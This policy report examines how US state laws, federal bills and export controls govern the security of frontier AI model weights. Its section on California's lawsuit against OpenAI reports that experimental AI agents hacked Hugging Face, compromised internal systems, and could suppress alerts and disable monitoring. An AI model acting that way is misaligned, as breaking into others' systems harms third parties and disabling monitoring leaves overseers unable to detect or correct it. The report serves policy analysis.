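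Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law still allows redactions, and the passages about how the company protects its weights are among the most likely to be redacted. The auditor might therefore be the only outsider who sees them.

An audit finding that a company broke a commitment doesn't trigger an automatic penalty, but it would give the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. The Senate-passed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allowed penalties for both a missing audit and a failure to follow the framework. Latham & Watkins confirms the penalty amounts and the attorney general's exclusive enforcement role for the law as enacted.

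### California's auditor laws

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that could increase the supply of auditors. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported.

A California State Senate press release describes SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework", under the state's Government Operations Agency, that takes effect on 1 January. Developers can decline to have their security examined, whereas Illinois requires audits. The scheme's value depends on whether customers, insurers or other governments start to ask for its assessments.

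Such an assessment could be more thorough than Illinois's compulsory audit. A California State Assembly committee analysis, written before the final amendments, described the verification organizations as "super-auditors" able to judge whether a model exceeds the minimum legal requirements. Whether a developer exceeds the minimum is the more useful question for weight security, because the legal minimum there is whatever the company has promised. A verification organization could tell a developer that its two-person rule works exactly as promised but wouldn't stop a criminal syndicate. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, and making the system voluntary may have been necessary to pass it.

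### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face. He had opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served a subpoena on the company, as the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced. The lawsuit is the most serious step a US state has taken over security at a frontier developer, but it doesn't appear to have been brought under SB 53.

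Bonta argues that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its testing. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that this failure created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, a general California law on business conduct. The press accounts don't mention SB 53 or describe any theft of OpenAI's weights. The attack went from OpenAI's test environment to another company.

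The complaint is still relevant to weight security. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that experimental agents also compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. The lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company relies on the same kind of monitoring to detect someone copying a model.

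The older laws also allow stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he objects to, whereas SB 53's penalty clause allows only a fine. He alleges that OpenAI's public assurances about safety were deceptive. If the court agrees, developers could also be liable under general business law for what they publish about security, including in states with no frontier AI law.

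OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta's office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If an attorney general with a subpoena struggles to find out what happened, the Office of Emergency Services is unlikely to learn more from the summaries that companies send it.

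OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The stated aim is to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. Such an amendment could turn part of SB 53 into a real security requirement, though one aimed more at models escaping than at people stealing them.

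No public record shows whether any developer has reported stolen weights to California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. The summary doesn't have to include thefts that caused no injuries.

### The three laws under the six questions

These answers would change if Congress displaced the state laws, as some federal proposals would.

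| Question | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule in force? | Yes, since January 2026 | No, from January 2027 | No. The law starts in January 2027 and its framework duty in January 2028 |
| Whom and what does it cover? | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 calculations, for theft and alteration of unreleased weights | The same, if the model has a link to the state | The same as California |
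| Does it require protection, or only disclosure? | Disclosure, and compliance with the company's own framework | The same, with a more detailed account | The same as California |
| Against which attacker? | Insiders and outsiders, with no level of skill or resources named | The same | The same |
| Who checks? | The Office of Emergency Services reviews reports, and the attorney general can sue | A new office reviews reports and can make rules, and the attorney general can sue | Auditors hired by the developers from 2028, a state agency and the attorney general |
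| Has a breach had consequences? | The attorney general has sued OpenAI over its testing, apparently under older laws | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |

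## United States federal law: voluntary programmes and pending bills

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute specifically requires frontier developers to protect their model weights. The federal government relies on a voluntary testing programme and a voluntary accord with company leaders. Pending bills would go further, but Congress has not passed any of them.

### The reporting duty of 2023

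The federal government once had a compulsory rule on the security of model weights. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers had to tell the government who owned and held the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected the weights, and how they guarded the training process against sophisticated attackers. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were.

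This was only a disclosure duty, but officials would have learned of any poor protection. President Donald Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in January 2025, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He needed no vote in Congress, and a later president could revoke Trump's orders just as easily. The three state laws and the main House bill still use the 10^26 threshold.

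### Early access under Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary programme for testing the most capable models before release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and NIST build a classified benchmark. The NSA sets the score above which a system counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer that opts in gives the agencies access for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and the agencies help choose which trusted partners get the model next. Under Section 3, nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing, pre-clearance or permits.

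The programme mostly addresses the security threats that models pose to others. The benchmark is meant to identify models that could, for example, find and exploit flaws in other people's software. It does not measure how well developers protect their models' weights. The order also creates a clearinghouse at the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. This may make developers' systems a little safer, but it does not require developers to protect anything.

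The White House finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model.

This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how the agencies protect what companies share with them. The risk depends largely on the kind of access, because testers who run a model on government machines need a copy of the weights, while those who query it on the developer's servers never hold them.

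Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the programme's main use is to give the government early notice of new hacking capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some methods must stay secret but wants public thresholds. She points out that the US government long published technical limits for encryption in its export rules, so companies knew their obligations while its assessment methods stayed classified.

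Some critics doubt that the programme is voluntary. While officials were still writing the framework, the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days through an export control order, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. A former White House staffer argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the order had in practice created a licensing regime whose requirements nobody, including the administration, knew.

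These events show that the government can put heavy pressure on a developer, but not that Order 14409 itself compels anyone, since the Anthropic shutdown was based on export law. Officials could use the same pressure to demand better protection of model weights, but if the standard is unpublished, companies can't reliably meet it and courts can't enforce it.

### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Trump signed an accord on AI with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

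The measures the Associated Press describes do not cover the theft of model weights, security levels or types of attacker. A safety auditor could reasonably examine how a company guards its models, but a company that kept this out of the audit would face no legal penalty. The accord leaves room for later regulation, so signing it doesn't commit the companies or the president to opposing a law.

### A power to set minimum requirements

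The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the bill that comes closest to a federal security standard. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, that they had released in June.

The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places most of its duties on large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. They must also have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The bill would therefore cover many start-ups that the state laws exempt and that earn little but spend billions of their investors' money.

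Section 4 would require each large developer to write, follow and publish a framework that includes its "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This is close to the wording of the state laws, though "nonpublic" is clearer than "unreleased" because it plainly includes the weights of a model that customers can use over the internet but can't download.

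Under section 3, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks, covering every topic in section 4, and would review them at least once a year. The under secretary could, for instance, require each framework to include defences against criminal syndicates, or refer to one of NIST's catalogues of controls. No state official has as clear a power to set minimum requirements.

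A developer could still argue that the minimum requirements govern what the document must discuss and leave the strength of the defences to the company. But the bill defines a framework as protocols that "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, which supports the stricter reading. The penalty clause also leaves a gap, because it covers violations of section 4, which doesn't expressly require a framework to meet the rules issued under section 3. Congress could fix both problems by adding one sentence to the bill.

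Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks, as in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed independent verification organization. This body would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, and the company would have to give it access to staff, records and systems.

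Under the bill's unusual definition, adequate safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, including risk from how the developer stores it. A very useful model might therefore pass with mediocre security. A company would face a fine for refusing access or misreporting its actions, but not simply for failing to make a recommended repair. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, however, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

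The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and could tie the restriction to missing "safeguards or security measures". A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. An order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue the forbidden activity. That could include a cloud company, which the bill's ordinary duties don't cover.

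The maximum penalty for other breaches of section 4 would be $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that ignored its own rules on access to model weights for 90 days could owe up to $90 million.

The bill would require frontier developers of any size to report a theft of model weights to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. They would also have to report unauthorised access and tampering. Unlike the state laws, the bill would require a report even if no one had been hurt.

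By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm dates the bill to June, probably because of the earlier draft. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, so the details of the July text may change.

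### Sending weights to the NSA

Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, would make testing compulsory. According to *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, a developer's two main duties would be to list each frontier model in a public register and to give the NSA the model's weights at least 21 days before offering it across state lines or abroad. The NSA's AI Security Center would run a test-bed, which outside researchers could use at subsidised rates.

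A developer that skipped either step would get seven days' notice to withdraw the model, then face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day it stayed available. A new board led by NIST would set technical thresholds and issue cybersecurity guidance, but PolicyRisk mentions no duty on developers to protect their own copies of the model. At the end of August the bill had no cosponsors. Its prospects may have improved since, because Crowell & Moring name Warner as a possible next chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

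Under this bill, a model would be safe from thieves only if both the company and the NSA protected it. If the chance of theft in a given year were 10 percent at the company and 2 percent at the NSA, and the two were independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8 percent. Even a very well-guarded second copy adds some risk, because it does nothing to protect the first.

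The NSA's store would also be an unusually attractive target. It would hold the best models of several competing companies, together with the software, settings and code libraries needed to run them, so a thief would not have to work out a model's architecture. Outside researchers at the test-bed would add to the number of possible insiders, although the bill would set rules for their participation and limit what they could publish.

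Supporters can answer that the NSA knows more about foreign intelligence services than any AI company does, and that it may find weaknesses the developer missed. Both are good reasons to involve the agency, but it has had serious leaks of its own. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA.

The risk would be much smaller if the NSA examined each model where it was already stored. PolicyRisk describes the duty in one place as providing the weights and in another as giving access to them. The second wording might allow NSA staff to work inside the company's secure enclave, but the company could then watch the tests and learn what the agency was looking for. The European Commission faces the same problem, which is why it can tell a provider to switch off logging.

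If Congress decides that the NSA needs its own copies, the law should specify how the agency must store them, when it must delete them and who pays if it loses one. PolicyRisk's summary mentions none of this. Other governments might also cite the American rule to demand their own copies.

### Guidance without a duty

The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act deals more directly with theft than either of the other bills, but it would bind only the government. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced it, and the House has a companion bill. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* reports that the NSA's AI Security Center would write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft, sabotage and espionage. It would cover model weights, training environments and suppliers.

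The bill concerns models whose theft could severely harm national security, such as those that match human experts in hacking or biological weapons. The NSA would interview experts and visit facilities to write the guidance. It would report to the congressional intelligence committees after 180 days and again a year later, each time with a public version.

ExecutiveGov's article describes no duty on companies to follow the guidance and no penalty for ignoring it, though a caption calling it "security standards" could mislead readers who skim. The guidance could still be valuable because it would name foreign states as the attackers to plan for. A regulator with the powers in the FRONTIER Act could then turn parts of it into binding rules.

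Other bills use similar language for different purposes. According to Crowell & Moring, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for organisations that use AI agents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down. Both could limit the damage from a model that escapes its developer's control, but a shutdown switch on the developer's servers would not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

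### The November framework

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy paper from November 2026, proposes a stricter system. It names no author or organisation and reads more like a political platform than a technical study, which makes it hard to judge how much support the plan has. The plan has no legal force and would need a bill before Congress could vote on it.

The plan's main element is a hazard scale for AI models. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the scale's levels and the safeguards each requires. They would consider how far a model could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and how likely people are to lose control of it. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

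The scale follows the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set for laboratories that handle germs. Both systems impose stricter rules for greater hazards. Under the AI scale, a model's developer would no longer make the first judgement about its danger.

The hazard scale would describe the harm a model could do, while RAND's security levels describe the attackers a facility should be able to stop. The agencies would still have to connect the two, for instance by requiring SL4 for any model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The paper doesn't connect them, so a company couldn't yet use it to plan a building or order equipment.

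Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The paper compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards matched the model's danger and protected it "from theft and misuse". Unlike Warner's plan, this proposal wouldn't require the government to keep copies of the weights. It would also cover physical security, which inspectors can judge far better on site than from documents.

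The paper says much less about what would happen if the examiners found bad security. Its section on consequences deals mostly with military AI, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems could face civil liability and penalties. These penalties don't clearly cover a company that openly left its commercial model badly protected, yet examiners without the power to impose a penalty or stop work could do little more than object.

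### Preemption

A federal law could also weaken existing rules by preempting, or displacing, state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the Great American AI Act of June 2026 had a narrower clause that would have displaced only state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and only for three years.

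The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states, with no time limit, from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. Most of what California, New York and Illinois require on weight security falls into these areas. A state might argue that its existing law isn't "new", but the ban on enforcing such laws suggests that the sponsors meant to cover existing laws too.

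The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. During that time, California might be unable to enforce its own framework duty, and no federal duty would yet have replaced it. The Act would eventually give companies stronger duties, and Congress could avoid the gap by having preemption and the federal framework duty take effect on the same day.

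A state law that directly ordered companies to protect their weights might survive, since it would not regulate disclosure, audits or reporting. General laws that don't target AI developers would survive, so California could probably continue its lawsuit against OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law.

In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for a federal minimum that states could exceed. It also wanted the government, not companies, to set mandatory standards. Trahan's reported rewrite would move towards the coalition's position on preemption, because it would displace only state laws less strict than the federal one. OpenAI and Anthropic both favour some preemption, though OpenAI favours a broader form. The Readiness Act does not raise the preemption question,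 because its guidance would not bind companies and state laws therefore could not conflict with it.

### After the November elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. They won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will therefore choose which AI bills the committees take up. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

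After the elections, most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join all the Democrats, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives along with all the Democrats.

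Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably achievable. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV. A presidential veto is the bigger obstacle, because Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

Weight security may be one of the easier subjects to legislate on. Wiblin expects broad support for a law requiring companies to prevent the theft of their weights before they train more powerful models, because members of both parties dislike the idea of China having better access to American models than the US government has. He treats such theft as possible, not proven. His forecast is plausible, but support could shrink once a bill specified an expensive level of protection.

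Democrats haven't settled how to proceed on AI legislation. On 1 December, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI. Schumer hasn't taken a position on such a committee. Some incoming House committee leaders oppose a special panel because it would take work away from them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation to help write bills.

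In early December, hearings about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy added to the pressure on Congress. The immediate proposals concern chip exports. Bills that haven't passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The federal position under the six questions

The answers for the three bills show what each would do if Congress passed it in its 2026 form.

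| Question | Order 14409 and the White House Accord | FRONTIER Act | Secure A.I. Development Act | Advanced AI Security Readiness Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rule in force? | The programmes exist, but they are voluntary | No, introduced in the House | No, introduced in the Senate | No, introduced in both chambers |
| Whom and what does it cover? | Developers that take part. The order covers testing, and the accord covers safety audits | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones, for theft and alteration of nonpublic weights | Providers of frontier models, for testing before release | The NSA, which would write guidance on theft, sabotage and espionage |
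| Does it require protection, or only disclosure? | Neither | Compliance with the company's own framework, with minimum requirements to follow | Registration and access for the NSA | Neither, for companies |
| Against which attacker? | None named in public | Left to the under secretary's rules | None named for the developer's own copy | Foreign states |
| Who checks? | Federal agencies test models in secret, and auditors assess safety | Yearly auditors, licensed verifiers for the largest developers, and the Department of Commerce | The NSA tests models, and the attorney general can seek fines | Nobody checks companies |
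| Has a breach had consequences? | No legal duty to breach | Not yet possible | Not yet possible | No penalty for companies |

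## Security conditions attached to chip and model exports

The United States can use export licences for American AI chips to impose security conditions on data centres outside its jurisdiction, such as those in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur. Under US export law, the Commerce Department can require a licence to ship chips abroad, to send them on to another country (reexport) or to hand them to someone else in the same country (in-country transfer). A data centre owner who breaks the security conditions of a licence risks getting no more chips.

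Security conditions on exports can bind whoever operates a facility, even a company that only hosts another firm's models. Most of the laws described so far don't cover these hosting companies. But conditions on chip exports don't apply to an American developer's own servers in the United States.

The threat to cut off chip supply also works only if the government is willing to lose the sale. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China. By May 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers, though none had shipped. A data-centre owner who sees such approvals may doubt that he will lose his supply if he breaks a condition.

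### The weight control in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule contained the most detailed security conditions so far. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The White House (2025) wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions.

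BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also created an export category, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. BIS argued that such models could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also expected the same models to bring large benefits when used by vetted organisations "operating under secure conditions".

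The control applied to a model's weights and largely didn't restrict remote use. Approved data-centre operators could still let foreign customers query a model over the internet. The security conditions also exempted intentional publication, so they wouldn't have stopped a developer from releasing its weights publicly.

### What an approved data centre had to do

A data-centre operator could avoid applying for a licence for every shipment by becoming a "validated end user", a customer that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS set 19 conditions for this status, some of which limited where companies could put their chips. For example, a US company with worldwide approval could install at most half of its AI computing power outside the United States, and at most 7 percent in any one country that wasn't on a list of close allies.

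An approved operator could store covered model weights in the allied countries. It could also store them in most other countries if a company from an allied country owned or ran the facility and the facility met the main security conditions. It could not store them in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo.

Every approved data centre had to meet NIST's main catalogue of security controls at the FedRAMP High level, which the US government uses for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. BIS put model weights and proprietary training techniques in the highest category for secrecy, integrity and availability. The conditions therefore covered both theft and sabotage, and protected some research insights as well as model weights.

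The building rules resembled a less strict version of the SL5 draft's Red Zone. Server areas could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to install tamper detection and have procedures to prevent anyone, including a host government, from seizing the chips.

The operator had to keep covered weights on devices that no other organisation used. It also had to examine every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the output rate each one legitimately needed, and cap output at that rate. If the cap was high enough for someone to copy out the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a few well-defined functions, such as answering queries, and had to withstand attempts to extract the model.

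For a model with one trillion parameters of one byte each, the six-month threshold is about half a megabit per second (8 × 10^12 bits divided by 15.8 million seconds). That is enough to send about 300 answers at once, at 50 tokens a second each. Any large commercial service would exceed it, so it would need the restricted interface. Unlike the SL5 draft, BIS didn't require the cap to be implemented in hardware.

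Staff with unescorted access had to pass background checks. Operators had to exclude people on US sanctions lists and anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. Former employees of companies from those countries needed extra vetting. These tests are easy to apply, but they catch only people with a suspicious employment history. Operators would have to rely on the insider-threat programme, which BIS also required, to find employees recruited by foreign intelligence services.

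BIS did not set a security level on RAND's scale. Its rules on ownership, staff and transfers were clearly aimed at China and other embargoed countries, which made the adversary much clearer than it is in the EU's Article 55. It is doubtful that the technical measures would have stopped a determined intelligence service, since they did not include the isolated network that the SL5 task force considers necessary.

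### Reports and audits

Approved operators had to send BIS a count of the chips at each facility on 1 February and 1 August each year, including any they had lost, moved or resold. These reports did not cover copies of model weights. Operators also had to report theft or tampering in transit within 30 days, keep records for five years and tell BIS whenever they failed to meet a condition.

A private assessor accredited under the US government's cloud programme had to certify the NIST controls every year. Operators also had to cooperate when BIS audited their records and facilities, so BIS could have inspected server halls abroad. The AI Act doesn't give the European Commission that power even in Europe. BIS could have punished a breach by withdrawing its approval in one country or worldwide, by refusing further chips, or with other penalties under US law.

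### Abandoned in 2025, repealed in 2026

No data centre had to meet these conditions. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule and until 15 January 2026 for its main security requirements. In May 2025, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

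The decision came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS could have dropped the country limits and kept the security conditions, but it stopped enforcing both at the same time.

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, part of an unofficial copy of the regulations, still listed the data-centre conditions in June 2026, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for law in force.

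On 19 November 2026, a new BIS rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091. It also ended the programme of approved data centres, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The surviving parts concern chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of controls on foreign-made chips, and neither protects model weights. Lawyers drafting a future standard can still borrow from the repealed conditions, but no company has to follow them.

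### Chips for the Gulf

While the Diffusion Rule was suspended, the Commerce Department approved some large deals individually. On 19 November 2025, it authorised G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced chips. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that BIS was "engaging" with them about these requirements and would monitor compliance.

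Little else about the conditions is public. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called them a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish them. The department's announcement doesn't specify whether the conditions cover model weights or only chips, or which attackers the two companies must be able to stop. BIS is responsible for checking compliance but hasn't said whether its officials visit the sites, how often, or what they have found.

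Secret licence conditions can still be strict, and they still bind the licence holder. But if BIS later relaxed them to save a deal, outsiders would have no way of knowing. BIS could disclose more than it does, as it showed in January 2025 when it published its requirements for data centres in full.

### Megaspeed

A licence condition can fail if the buyer resells the chips or lets someone else use them remotely. Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer, diverted AI chips to China.

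Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and either re-exported them to China or made them available to Chinese companies. Bloomberg, according to Thairath Online, also reported that Megaspeed imported Nvidia equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining who paid for it. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it complies with US export controls. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China.

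Resold chips leave the government-approved site and its guards, cameras and vetted staff. With remote access, a customer in China can use the chips over the internet while they stay in the approved building, so a physical inspection would not detect this use. An inspector would have to check the customer accounts and who owns the customers.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need permission to send them US exports, and the department will probably refuse it, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Shilov (2026) noted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the listing might not stop all sales.

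The listing was an administrative decision based on concerns about diversion, and no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments referred only to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". US officials also suspect a former Megaspeed executive of working for Chinese intelligence, a suspicion China calls groundless. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over the destination of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, but this seems to be a separate case. One of the men is contesting all the charges, according to Singapore Law Watch.

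Even without a verdict, the Megaspeed case shows how slowly the main penalty, cutting off future deliveries, can work. The company was already under investigation in 2024 but could buy American chips without special permission until late 2026. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took it over. The Commerce Department maintains that it followed proper procedure. The penalty also does not recover chips that have already been exported.

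### The remote-access rule of November 2026

If Megaspeed did rent chips to Chinese customers, it is disputed whether that was illegal at the time. Since October 2023, US rules had banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the ban didn't expressly cover selling computing power to such a company. BIS now claims the ban already covered it.

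Law firms are sceptical of this claim. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. The firm also doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer powers, but Congress hasn't passed it.

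The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide computing power above a set threshold to companies from China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that share work or copy data between them count as one.

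The rule can also cover chips that a data centre already has. If the owner starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Centres that already rent chips this way must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face export restrictions. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation.

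This addresses the remote-access problem better than site inspections do, but a Chinese company could still try to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. Suppliers would also have to trace ownership through intermediaries, which is difficult if a customer lies. Data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

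BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Some of these countries have added their own checks. Malaysia began requiring permits and 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance US AI chips in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026, its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

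None of this replaces the 2025 security conditions. The law firms' summaries describe rules on customers and destinations, but no requirements for encryption, guards or limits on output. A data centre with no Chinese customers could satisfy the remote-access control and still keep an American model's weights on an unencrypted disk. BIS could add security conditions when it grants a licence, as it did for G42 and Humain, but the rule doesn't specify them.

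### Chip location and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447), proposed in the US Congress to help enforce export controls, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. One method is for a trusted server to send the chip a message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip was not in mainland China.

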